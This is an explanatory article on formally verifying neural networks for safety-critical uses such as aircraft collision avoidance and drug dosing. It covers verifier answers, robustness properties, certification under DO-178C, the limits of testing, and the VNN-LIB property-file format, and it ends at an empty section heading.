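# Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

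## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Demand for such proofs comes mostly from fields where a wrong output can injure or kill. In the usual examples, a network may advise which way to turn an aircraft to avoid a collision, read road signs for a car, or choose the dose of a drug in a medical device.

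In a short 1949 paper, Alan Turing proved that a program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a small statement about each instruction, then combined these statements into a proof about the whole program. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that proofs about programs still follow this pattern, as do proofs about neural networks.

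Turing, however, had a definition of the factorial to check his program against. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, or of a correct translation from English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for these tasks. People therefore verify narrower statements that they can write down, such as "if another aircraft approaches from the left, the network advises turning right" or "the dose never raises the drug above a safe level". A network can satisfy all of these statements and still perform its task poorly.

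### A network as a fixed function

Once training has ended, a network is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. Numbers go in, a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps follows, and numbers come out. The steps come in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by constants (the weights), adds further constants (the biases), and passes each resulting sum through a simple non-linear function. In the networks that people verify, this is most often the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which passes a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

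ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7, while an input of −2 gives the sum −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Larger networks repeat this step many times, with each layer taking the previous layer's results as its inputs.

No programmer chooses the weights. A training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows what this does to readability by setting side by side two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. In one of them every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and a reader can work out on paper that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights of the kind that training produces:

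f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is harder to see what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the same maximum function.

### The question and its opposite

Suppose an engineer wants to use this second network with both inputs between 0 and 10, and needs the output never to exceed 10.1. That is a property, a condition on the inputs together with a condition that the outputs must then meet. With X for the set of allowed inputs and Y for the set of acceptable outputs, the verification question is whether

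for every x ∈ X, f(x) ∈ Y.

The network passes at the corners (10, 10), where its output is 9.994, and (0, 10), where it is 10.042, but fails at (10, 0), where it is 10.853. The failing inputs fill a small triangle next to that corner. The triangle covers less than 0.3 per cent of the square, so a hundred tests at random points would all miss it about three times in four.

No program can try every point of the square, since there are infinitely many. A verifier, the program that takes a network and a property and tries to settle the matter, turns the question round. The statement "every x in X gives an acceptable output" is false exactly when

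there is an x ∈ X with f(x) ∉ Y.

Verifying a neural network can be framed as a search for a counterexample, which is an input in the allowed set X for which the network's output violates the required property. Computer scientists have studied such constraint problems for decades, and verification borrows their terms for the two possible answers. The problem is "satisfiable" if a counterexample exists and "unsatisfiable" if none does.

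If the verifier finds such an x, the answer is *sat*, for satisfiable, and the x is a counterexample. For the engineer's property, (10, 0) is one. If no such x exists, the answer is *unsat*, and the property holds for all of X. If the verifier cannot decide, or runs out of time, the answer is *unknown*. Sat means that the property fails, because the solver was given a description of failure to satisfy, though newcomers often read it as good news. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, state that each property file in their annual contest between verifiers defines what would count as a counterexample. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give this convention a formal meaning in the standard language for such files. Other papers use different terms. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms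 for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write "holds", "violated" and "unknown", while *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses only "true", or "false" with a counterexample.

An unsat answer is easy to produce by hand if the engineer can promise that the first input is never larger than the second. The third ReLU then receives zero or a negative number and contributes nothing. The other two receive numbers that are never negative and pass them on. What remains of the network is

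f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07,

which cannot exceed 10.042 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. A few lines of algebra have covered infinitely many inputs. Networks of practical size do not collapse so conveniently, and verifiers need computed bounds and splits into cases to get through them.

The two decisive answers, sat and unsat, come with different evidence. Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample. An unsat answer normally comes with no comparable evidence, so its user has to trust the verifier. Testing has a similar asymmetry, since a failed test is a counterexample as conclusive as any that a verifier finds, while a passed test settles the matter only for the input tested. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) object to testing in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* because it checks one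 particular input and not the whole admissible set.

### Physical ranges and local robustness

For some networks, an engineer can write X directly because every input is a physical quantity. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. A property gives a range for each input and restricts which advisory the system may issue.

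Images do not allow this. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a stop sign as ranges of pixel values. The usual way out is to start from one image x₀ whose correct label is known and to ask only about its near neighbours. This is local robustness, the property that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of one chosen input. Part of the literature, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), uses the name adversarial robustness. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with i* for the correct label and yⱼ for the score that the network gives to label j,

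X = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Y = { y : yᵢ* > yⱼ for every j ≠ i* }.

The set X is a ball of radius ε around x₀. The subscript p specifies how distance is measured, which determines the ball's shape. With p = ∞, the most common choice, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. Every pixel value can then change independently by up to ε, so the "ball" is a box. The condition on Y requires the correct label to have the highest score for every input in X.

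The 2026 competition includes three networks that sort German road signs into 43 classes. They are small for computer vision networks, and to run on modest hardware they replace ReLUs with steps that keep only the sign of a number. The most accurate of them classifies 96.45 per cent of the German test images correctly. Its input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers. If these are whole numbers and each may change by at most 1, the ball around a single photograph holds up to 3 to the power 12,288 images, a number with more than 5,800 digits. Testing can check only a negligible fraction of these images, but a single proof covers all of them and every fractional value in between.

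The ball still covers only a small part of what a driver would mean by reading a sign reliably. It excludes a second photograph of the same sign taken from a few metres further back. It also excludes the vandalised stop sign that Albarghouthi mentions, where a few marks can make a vehicle miss the sign, because such marks change some pixels a great deal and a small ε allows only small changes.

### Sound and complete verifiers

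A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

Two entrants in the 2026 competition show what happens when one or the other is missing. SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It samples many inputs, adjusts the most promising ones to push the outputs towards their extremes, and returns unsat if the most extreme outputs it finds are acceptable. The true extremes may lie further out, so an unsat from SobolBox is a kind of test result, meaning only that a systematic search found no fault. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the main part of the contest, the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 unsat answers and counted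 two of its results as incorrect. Other errors may have gone undetected, because the correct answer to most of the problems is not known in advance and a false unsat usually comes to light only when another tool produces a counterexample.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the outputs, then returns unsat if the bounds prove the property and unknown if they do not. The bounds are conservative and can be too loose to prove a true property, but this kind of error is harmless. *FAME* (2026) calls it a "don't know" state. SuperSimple obtained 544 unsat answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which goes on to split undecided problems into cases, obtained 1,982.

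Completeness guarantees an answer only if the verifier has unlimited time. For the most common networks and properties, the decision problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even α,β-CROWN left about 200 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest without a correct answer within the time limits. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete verifier can miss some valid proofs, but an unsound one can put a false proof into a safety file. A method that is sound on paper can still produce false proofs if the program that implements it has a bug or makes a rounding error.

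### The network, the system and the running device

A proof about f covers only f, and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows how much that leaves out. Its network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. The network has five inputs (drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and a single output, the dose. It is a research case built on simulated patients, and no hospital uses it.

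The verifier checks one dose at a time. For any concentration up to the safe limit, the dose the network proposes must not raise the peak above that limit. Whether a patient stays below the limit through an unlimited series of doses is a separate question, because each dose changes the state of the body, which in turn affects the network's next dose. Sirman and colleagues prove this larger claim in a proof assistant (a program that checks a human-guided proof step by step), using the network property and equations for how the body absorbs and clears the drug. They first state what safety means for the whole system, then ask which property of the network would suffice to prove it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) follows the same order for a vancomycin device with the same five inputs, starting with system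 safety and then turning to the part network verification plays in it.

Neither proof can show that the equations describe a real patient, that the limit is the right one, or that the sensor reads the concentration correctly. These are questions of validation, which uses measurements and trials to find out whether a system does what people need it to do in the world. Sirman and colleagues model the body as a single well-mixed volume, and they did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. A network that prescribed almost no drug to every patient would pass the overdose proof but leave the infection untreated.

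Runtime monitoring differs from both in its timing. Verification takes place before the device is in use and covers all of X, while a monitor runs alongside the device and checks only the current input and output. It can raise an alarm when an input falls outside X, where the proof no longer applies, or replace a dangerous output with a safer one. Sirman and colleagues mention one family of output filters, control barrier functions, which solve a small optimisation problem at every time step to keep the system inside a safe region. Such a filter needs a safe action to be available when it intervenes, and an aircraft already close to another may have none left.

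## Why an opaque network cannot be approved in the usual way

Most of the software that airlines have relied on for decades was never proved correct. Its makers got it approved in another way, and the case for verifying neural networks starts from the claim that a trained network cannot be approved that way.

Before safety-critical software goes into use, an approving authority needs good evidence that it does what it has to do. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from people who read the code and compare it with its requirements. Nobody can read a trained network in this way. Testing can supply some of the missing evidence, but not where failures must be extremely rare. The authority therefore needs another kind of evidence, and a mathematical proof is one candidate. Critics have disputed most steps of this argument, and some of their objections are partly right.

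### How ordinary flight software wins approval

The standard example is DO-178C, the guidance that makers of airliner software follow to obtain approval. Its five levels of strictness run from E, which imposes no objectives, to A, which imposes 71 according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Much of the work is tracing requirements to code. Engineers break system requirements down into software requirements, refine these until a programmer can write code from them, and record which lines of code serve which requirement. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and that every piece of code has a requirement to justify it. Testers then derive their tests from the requirements.

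Structural coverage analysis then identifies which parts of the code those tests never ran. An unused line means either that a test is missing or that the line serves no requirement and might do something nobody intended. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B also requires every decision to take each of its possible outcomes. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this analysis checks how thorough the tests were and is not itself a form of testing.

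Holloway also points out that DO-178C implicitly assumes software is safe if it meets its requirements, provided that those requirements include everything safety depends on. Soon after the standard appeared in 2011, Holloway reported that nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed how the assumption can fail, because the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified.

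### What happens to tracing, review and coverage

Requirements for a neural network do not specify its individual weights. Training adjusts all the weights together, so each one contributes a little to many outputs, and no particular part of the network implements a requirement such as "advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left." SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aviation standards suit machine learning. A later presentation on a draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts ordinary software, which people design for others to read and trace, with a learned model, whose low-level design comes from a machine and does not trace directly to any function.

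*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report on aviation and machine learning that says the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also calls the behaviour of networks non-deterministic by design, which is wrong for the networks that people verify, since their weights no longer change after training. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) treats fixing the weights before flight as the step that makes a thorough analysis possible. Engineers can still repeat a test, but they can no longer work out from the requirements what the result should be for an input they have not tried.

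Opacity also makes review harder. The readable one of Bollig's two small networks has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a reviewer who knows that it should return the larger input would notice a wrong sign. If someone copied the weight 0.84 in the trained network as 0.48, the output for the inputs (4, 9) would drop from 9.026 to about 5.5. This is a large error, but the faulty formula looks no more suspicious than the correct one.

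Coverage analysis is still possible, but it reveals almost nothing. The code of a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, and the same lines run for every input. The only decision is whether a sum is positive. In a network of realistic size, one input will normally make some sums positive and others negative, which exercises both outcomes. Because the decision has only one condition, that input even meets the Level A criterion. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also notes that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

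Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting neurons, the units of a layer that each produce one number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a tool that finds inputs on which networks trained for the same task disagree. It also introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as the network version of statement coverage. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, ten random inputs ran every line of code in all fifteen networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons in any network.

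Higher neuron coverage suggests more varied tests, since in one digit-reading network two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits only about 46. For approval, though, neuron coverage is not comparable to statement coverage. When a line of code never runs, reviewers can ask which requirement it serves, but no neuron serves a requirement. Full coverage also doesn't rule out faults. The complete test set for three detectors of malicious PDF files activated every neuron, yet starting from 2,000 of those test inputs, *DeepXplore* found between 789 and 1,253 altered inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong each time.

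Later work has not resolved this problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and robustness. It also objects that a test set may reach high coverage simply because it shares the training set's biases, a problem that a better measure would not remove. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out that a test set of only edge cases can expose many faults and still have low coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on the method, still lists the connection between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

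### How far testing reaches

If reading the network is out of the question, an engineer might simply test it for longer. Suppose that it fails on a random input with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p were as large as 3/n, that chance would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that

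p < 3/n.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives 4.6 instead of 3 as the figure for 99 per cent confidence. The most familiar target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting it with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli used a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

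Ordinary flight software cannot pass this test either. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the airliner figure formally excludes software faults. Authorities accept traced and reviewed code in place of statistics that nobody can collect. A neural network has no traced code, so the missing statistics matter much more.

These calculations assume that testing runs at the pace of real use, but a network can run far faster. If a collision-avoidance network issues one advisory per second, 3 billion hours amount to about 10¹³ advisories. A computer that evaluates a million of them per second would finish in about four months. Butler and Finelli allow for this exception. By their figures, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 days. Two decades after their first paper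 on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation has made very long test runs feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the test can correctly tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking the answers is a serious difficulty for networks, because people train them mainly for tasks where no program can supply the right answer, so somebody would have to label test images, for example, by hand.

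Ladkin adds the conditions that somebody must notice every failure and that the test inputs must follow exactly the distribution the software will meet in use. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it routinely fails at its normal task, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The software may have a long operating history without failures because that combination never came up. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that the history gave no reason to expect.

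### Adversarial examples

Trained networks also fail on such inputs, which are often very close to ordinary ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the network's decision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. A network classified a photograph as "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an invisible change to the pixel values, it classified the photograph as "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

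Simple arithmetic shows why deliberate changes to an image can affect a network's output far more than random ones. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, every weight has the same size m, and each pixel can change by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights raises each pixel that has a positive weight and lowers each pixel that has a negative one, which moves the score by εmn. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by no more than about εm√n. For road-sign images made up of 12,288 numbers, √n is about 111, so the deliberate change has roughly a hundred times the effect of a random one. The chance that random changes achieve even a tenth of the deliberate effect is less than one in 10²⁶. Much of the argument carries over to a ReLU network, because it behaves like a weighted sum within each small region of inputs. A tester who adds random noise to images may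 therefore never find a failure that an attacker can find in seconds.

How much this matters when nobody is attacking the network is open to dispute. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that aviation models failures as random natural events, and sensor noise is not chosen to exploit the network's weights. For noise alone, the random estimate is the right one. Other natural changes, such as lighting, are less harmless. Starting from 2,000 road images and altering only the lighting, *DeepXplore* found between 1,720 and 1,930 images for each of three driving networks on which the networks disagreed. A search chose the amount of light, but lighting also varies on real roads.

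### Secret networks and unintelligible ones

People call a network a "black box" for two different reasons. Its owner may withhold it, so that outsiders can send inputs and see outputs but never see the weights. Or the weights may be public, but people still cannot tell from them why the network produces its outputs. Guo and colleagues call this second problem "opacity." Secrecy and opacity can occur separately. A secret model may be a short list of rules that anyone would understand, while Bollig's trained network is printed in full but remains unclear.

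Verification addresses a network's opacity, but not the secrecy of its weights. A verifier calculates with the weights, so whoever runs it must have them. An owner can share the weights with an authority in confidence, or run the verifier in-house and publish the result. If the owner runs it in-house, outsiders have to trust that the network on sale is the one the owner verified.

Where owners will not share the weights, Levy and Perl propose certification by sampling. A public authority first sets the failure probability δ that it will accept and the size ε of the disturbances that the system must withstand. A tool called RoMA then randomly disturbs an input many times within ε and each time records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a standard transformation, the tool uses the curve to calculate how likely a wrong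 answer's score is to exceed a set threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category, such as images containing a pedestrian, and adds a margin of error.

This method works for networks of any design, and an authority can repeat it after every update. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of the true probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

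An error of up to 1 per cent is enormous, however, next to the target of one in a billion that Levy and Perl take over from aviation. Their margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. Even if the samples contain no failures, the margin alone must not exceed δ, and for a confidence level of 1 − α this takes

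n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

samples. With δ at one in a thousand and 99 per cent confidence, n is 2.3 million, which is easy. With δ at one in a billion it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that tests a million samples per second would need about 73,000 years. The bell curve offers no safe short cut, since it would have to be accurate for rare extremes that no sample has reached. Levy and Perl concede that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system. They apply the scheme to automatic emergency braking as a worked example but report no measurements from a real system. For moderate targets and random disturbances, sampling is a reasonable substitute when the weights are secret. It cannot replace a proof where the target is one in a billion or where someone may be looking for the worst case.

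### Readable models, explanations and track records

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that no one needs the opaque model. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program, to predict whether defendants will offend again. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests about as accurately. She expects similar results wherever the inputs are meaningful quantities. The ACAS Xu networks and the vancomycin controller seem to qualify, since each has five physical inputs, and their designers should explain why a readable model would not be adequate. Readable models are harder to build for camera images. Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, but a trained network still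 computes the comparison, so these models remain partly opaque.

Others keep the opaque network and add a second program to explain its outputs afterwards. Rudin objects that an explanation that always agreed with the network would be the network itself. Any simpler explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes this problem in heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. On a chest X-ray, the map may highlight the diseased part of a lung without showing which feature of that area mattered. Doctors then tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead of such explanations. Their criticism applies less to explanations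 that a verifier has proved for a stated set of inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European aviation authority asks for explainability, while its American counterpart puts more weight on the measured behaviour of the finished product.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, would not require an explanation at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing, because patients demonstrably benefit. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue more generally that a doctor may justifiably believe an output if it comes from a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can include verification and validation, robustness analysis, expert knowledge and a record of past successes. They add that a justified belief alone does not settle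 how the doctor should act.

This seems right when the record is long enough to establish reliability. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious injuries shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below one in a thousand, which is good enough for many treatments. Road crashes are also frequent enough to count. But no new flight system can build up a record before it enters service that supports a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For such targets, a supporter of London's view needs evidence of reliability other than a count of failures, such as a proof. A proof also fits easily into Durán and Jongsma's account, since they require reliability but not insight.

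### Whether opacity is the real motive

Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each row of the table is easy to understand. It lists a situation in the air and a score for each advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. But no reviewer could read all of the table's hundreds of millions of numbers, and because an optimisation program computed them, they are no easier to trace to individual requirements than a network's weights.

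The table is finite, so a simple program can check every row against a property. If the system interpolates between rows in the ordinary way, its scores stay between those of the neighbouring rows, so the check can be extended to the situations in between. A network has no such finite list to check. Opacity explains only why an authority cannot fall back on reading the network. People also prove properties of fully readable code, and DO-178C itself was published with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. They want proofs because there are too many inputs to test and the failures that matter are too rare to measure by counting them.

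Even so, a proof does not satisfy every assumption behind DO-178C. Correct software is safe only if its requirements are complete, and nobody can write complete requirements for a task such as recognising pedestrians. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no single method suffices at every level of criticality, and that formal verification covers only a subset of what certification requires. There is also little evidence of how reliable proofs are in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

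Except in very small cases, a proof also does not explain why the network behaves as it does. The hand calculation that reduced Bollig's trained network to one short formula explained what the network does on those inputs, but a verifier's proof may consist of bounds for thousands of separate cases. Engineers feel this lack of understanding most when a proof attempt fails. In ordinary software, a programmer traces a failure to a faulty line and corrects it. A verifier's counterexample identifies an input on which the network goes wrong, but there is usually no single faulty weight to correct, so the engineers have to retrain the network, which can change every weight, and then verify it again from the beginning.

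## Writing the property to be proved

A verifier checks only the formula an engineer gives it. If the formula leaves out part of a safety requirement, or states something slightly different, the proof can be correct while the system remains unsafe.

A toy brake controller shows how this happens, and it is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, is the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead, and the second, x₂, is the gap between them. The output y is the braking command:

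y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network does not brake when the closing speed is 0, and it gives y = 1 when the closing speed is 1 and the gap is 0. It also has a defect that only some kinds of property reveal.

### Kinds of property

For a classifier, local robustness means that the label stays the same near a chosen input. A controller has no label, so the condition limits how far its output may move. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

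for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

The toy controller outputs 0.6 at (0.8, 0.5). Changing each input by up to 0.05 changes the command by at most 0.1, so the robustness property holds at that point with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. This does not show that 0.6 is the correct command. A controller that never braked would also be perfectly robust, because its command would never change.

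To state what the right command is, an engineer writes an input-output rule. A sensible one for the toy controller is

for every x: x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₂ ≤ 0.1 implies y ≥ 0.8.

It holds because x₁ − x₂ is then at least 0.8. Rules of this kind exist for the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft and for networks that predict the remaining life of engine parts.

Other requirements concern how the output changes from one input to another. A network is monotonic in input i if raising that input alone never lowers the output:

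xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The toy controller is monotonic in the closing speed, as it should be. A larger gap should never increase the braking, but in this network it can. At a closing speed of 0.8, the braking command is 0.6 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.7 for a gap of 0.9. Neither command looks wrong on its own, so the counterexample is the pair of inputs. Database software has similar requirements. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes networks for estimating how many records a query will return, and these estimates must rise with the inputs.

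Fairness also compares two runs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, require that if two inputs differ only in a sensitive feature i, such as sex, the output is the same:

xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, implies f(x) = f(x′).

A lender's network can satisfy this formula and still disadvantage a group through its postcodes, because the formula holds every other feature fixed. Robustness also has a two-run version, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. No classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy it everywhere, because some neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows the label to change only near a decision boundary.

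Finally, a property can compare two networks f and g on a set R of inputs:

for every x ∈ R: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε.

For classifiers, the condition is usually that both networks choose the same label. The main use, according to Bollig, is to replace a large network safely with a smaller one. For example, removing the toy controller's second ReLU gives a smaller network that outputs 0 at (1, 1), where the original outputs 1. The two are far from equivalent, although both satisfy the rule for high speeds and small gaps. An equivalence check does not show which network is better. Here the smaller one no longer has the defect, and its braking never increases with the gap.

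### A file that describes failure

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB. Suppose that the brakes accept commands up to 1.5. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the requirement "y never exceeds 1.5" becomes:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
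(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (> Y_0 1.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X_0 is x₁ and X_1 is x₂. Each comparison sign comes before the two terms it compares, so the last line means y > 1.5, the opposite of the requirement. The file describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for values that satisfy every assertion. The toy controller's output never rises above 1, so no such values exist. The verifier returns unsat, which proves the requirement.

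The format leaves this reversal to the writer, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among its weaknesses. An engineer who forgets it and writes `(<= Y_0 1.5)` gets the answer `sat`, with a harmless input such as (0, 0) as the supposed counterexample. That false alarm will at least make someone check the file. The same mistake is dangerous with a network that always outputs 2, because no input gives y ≤ 1.5. The answer is then `unsat`, and a controller that breaks the requirement on every input appears to be proved safe.

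Reversing a condition also turns "and" into "or". *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cruise control whose acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. The network fails if its output is below −3 or above 1, so the writer has to put both cases into a single assertion joined by `or`. If they were written as two separate assertions, both would have to hold, and every network would pass because no number is both below −3 and above 1.

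### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Version 1.0 could describe only one run of one network, with one block of inputs and one block of outputs. To check monotonicity or equivalence, users had to merge two networks into one file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between two copies of the same network, and that the merged network is not the one the device will run.

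Even single-run properties needed workarounds. One benchmark in the 2026 competition checks whether a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear function of its inputs. Because of the format's limits, the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs. Another benchmark concerns electricity grids, whose physical laws involve sines and cosines. The format supported neither, so the designers built these calculations into extra layers of the network. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) found similar restrictions in the more convenient languages built on top of the verifiers, where a specification could mention only one use of one network.

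Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. It did not let writers choose between exact real numbers and the rounded numbers computers use.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version that has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means. A file now begins by declaring its networks, and there can be several. The following lines, which omit the version number and the 0-to-1 ranges, ask whether the toy controller ever brakes harder when only the gap grows:

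```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network brake2
  (equal-to brake)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (< B[0] D[0]))
```

The answer is sat, for example with A = (0.8, 0.5) and C = (0.8, 0.9). The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse results from one for the other. A similar line, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Files can also constrain values inside a network.

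Each declaration includes a type. A type checker rejects a file that mixes incompatible number types or refers to an input that does not exist. The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to calculate with exact numbers even though the device will round. Roy and colleagues accept that the results may then be wrong for the running device, but they want the writer of the file to make that choice knowingly.

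Writers can now also multiply variables. A car closing at speed v and braking at constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to lose that speed, which fits within a gap d when v² ≤ 2ad. The grammar still has no sine or cosine, so the electricity benchmark still needs its extra layers.

Version 2.0 has spread quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition came with a file in that version, and four of the six in the extended part exist only in that version. But the writer must still reverse the condition by hand and set the limits for each pixel separately. Cordeiro and colleagues needed a couple of thousand lines of version 1.0 to state the one-line robustness formula for a small image. They describe two languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, in which an engineer writes the formula once and a compiler produces the files.

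### Errors that no verifier can catch

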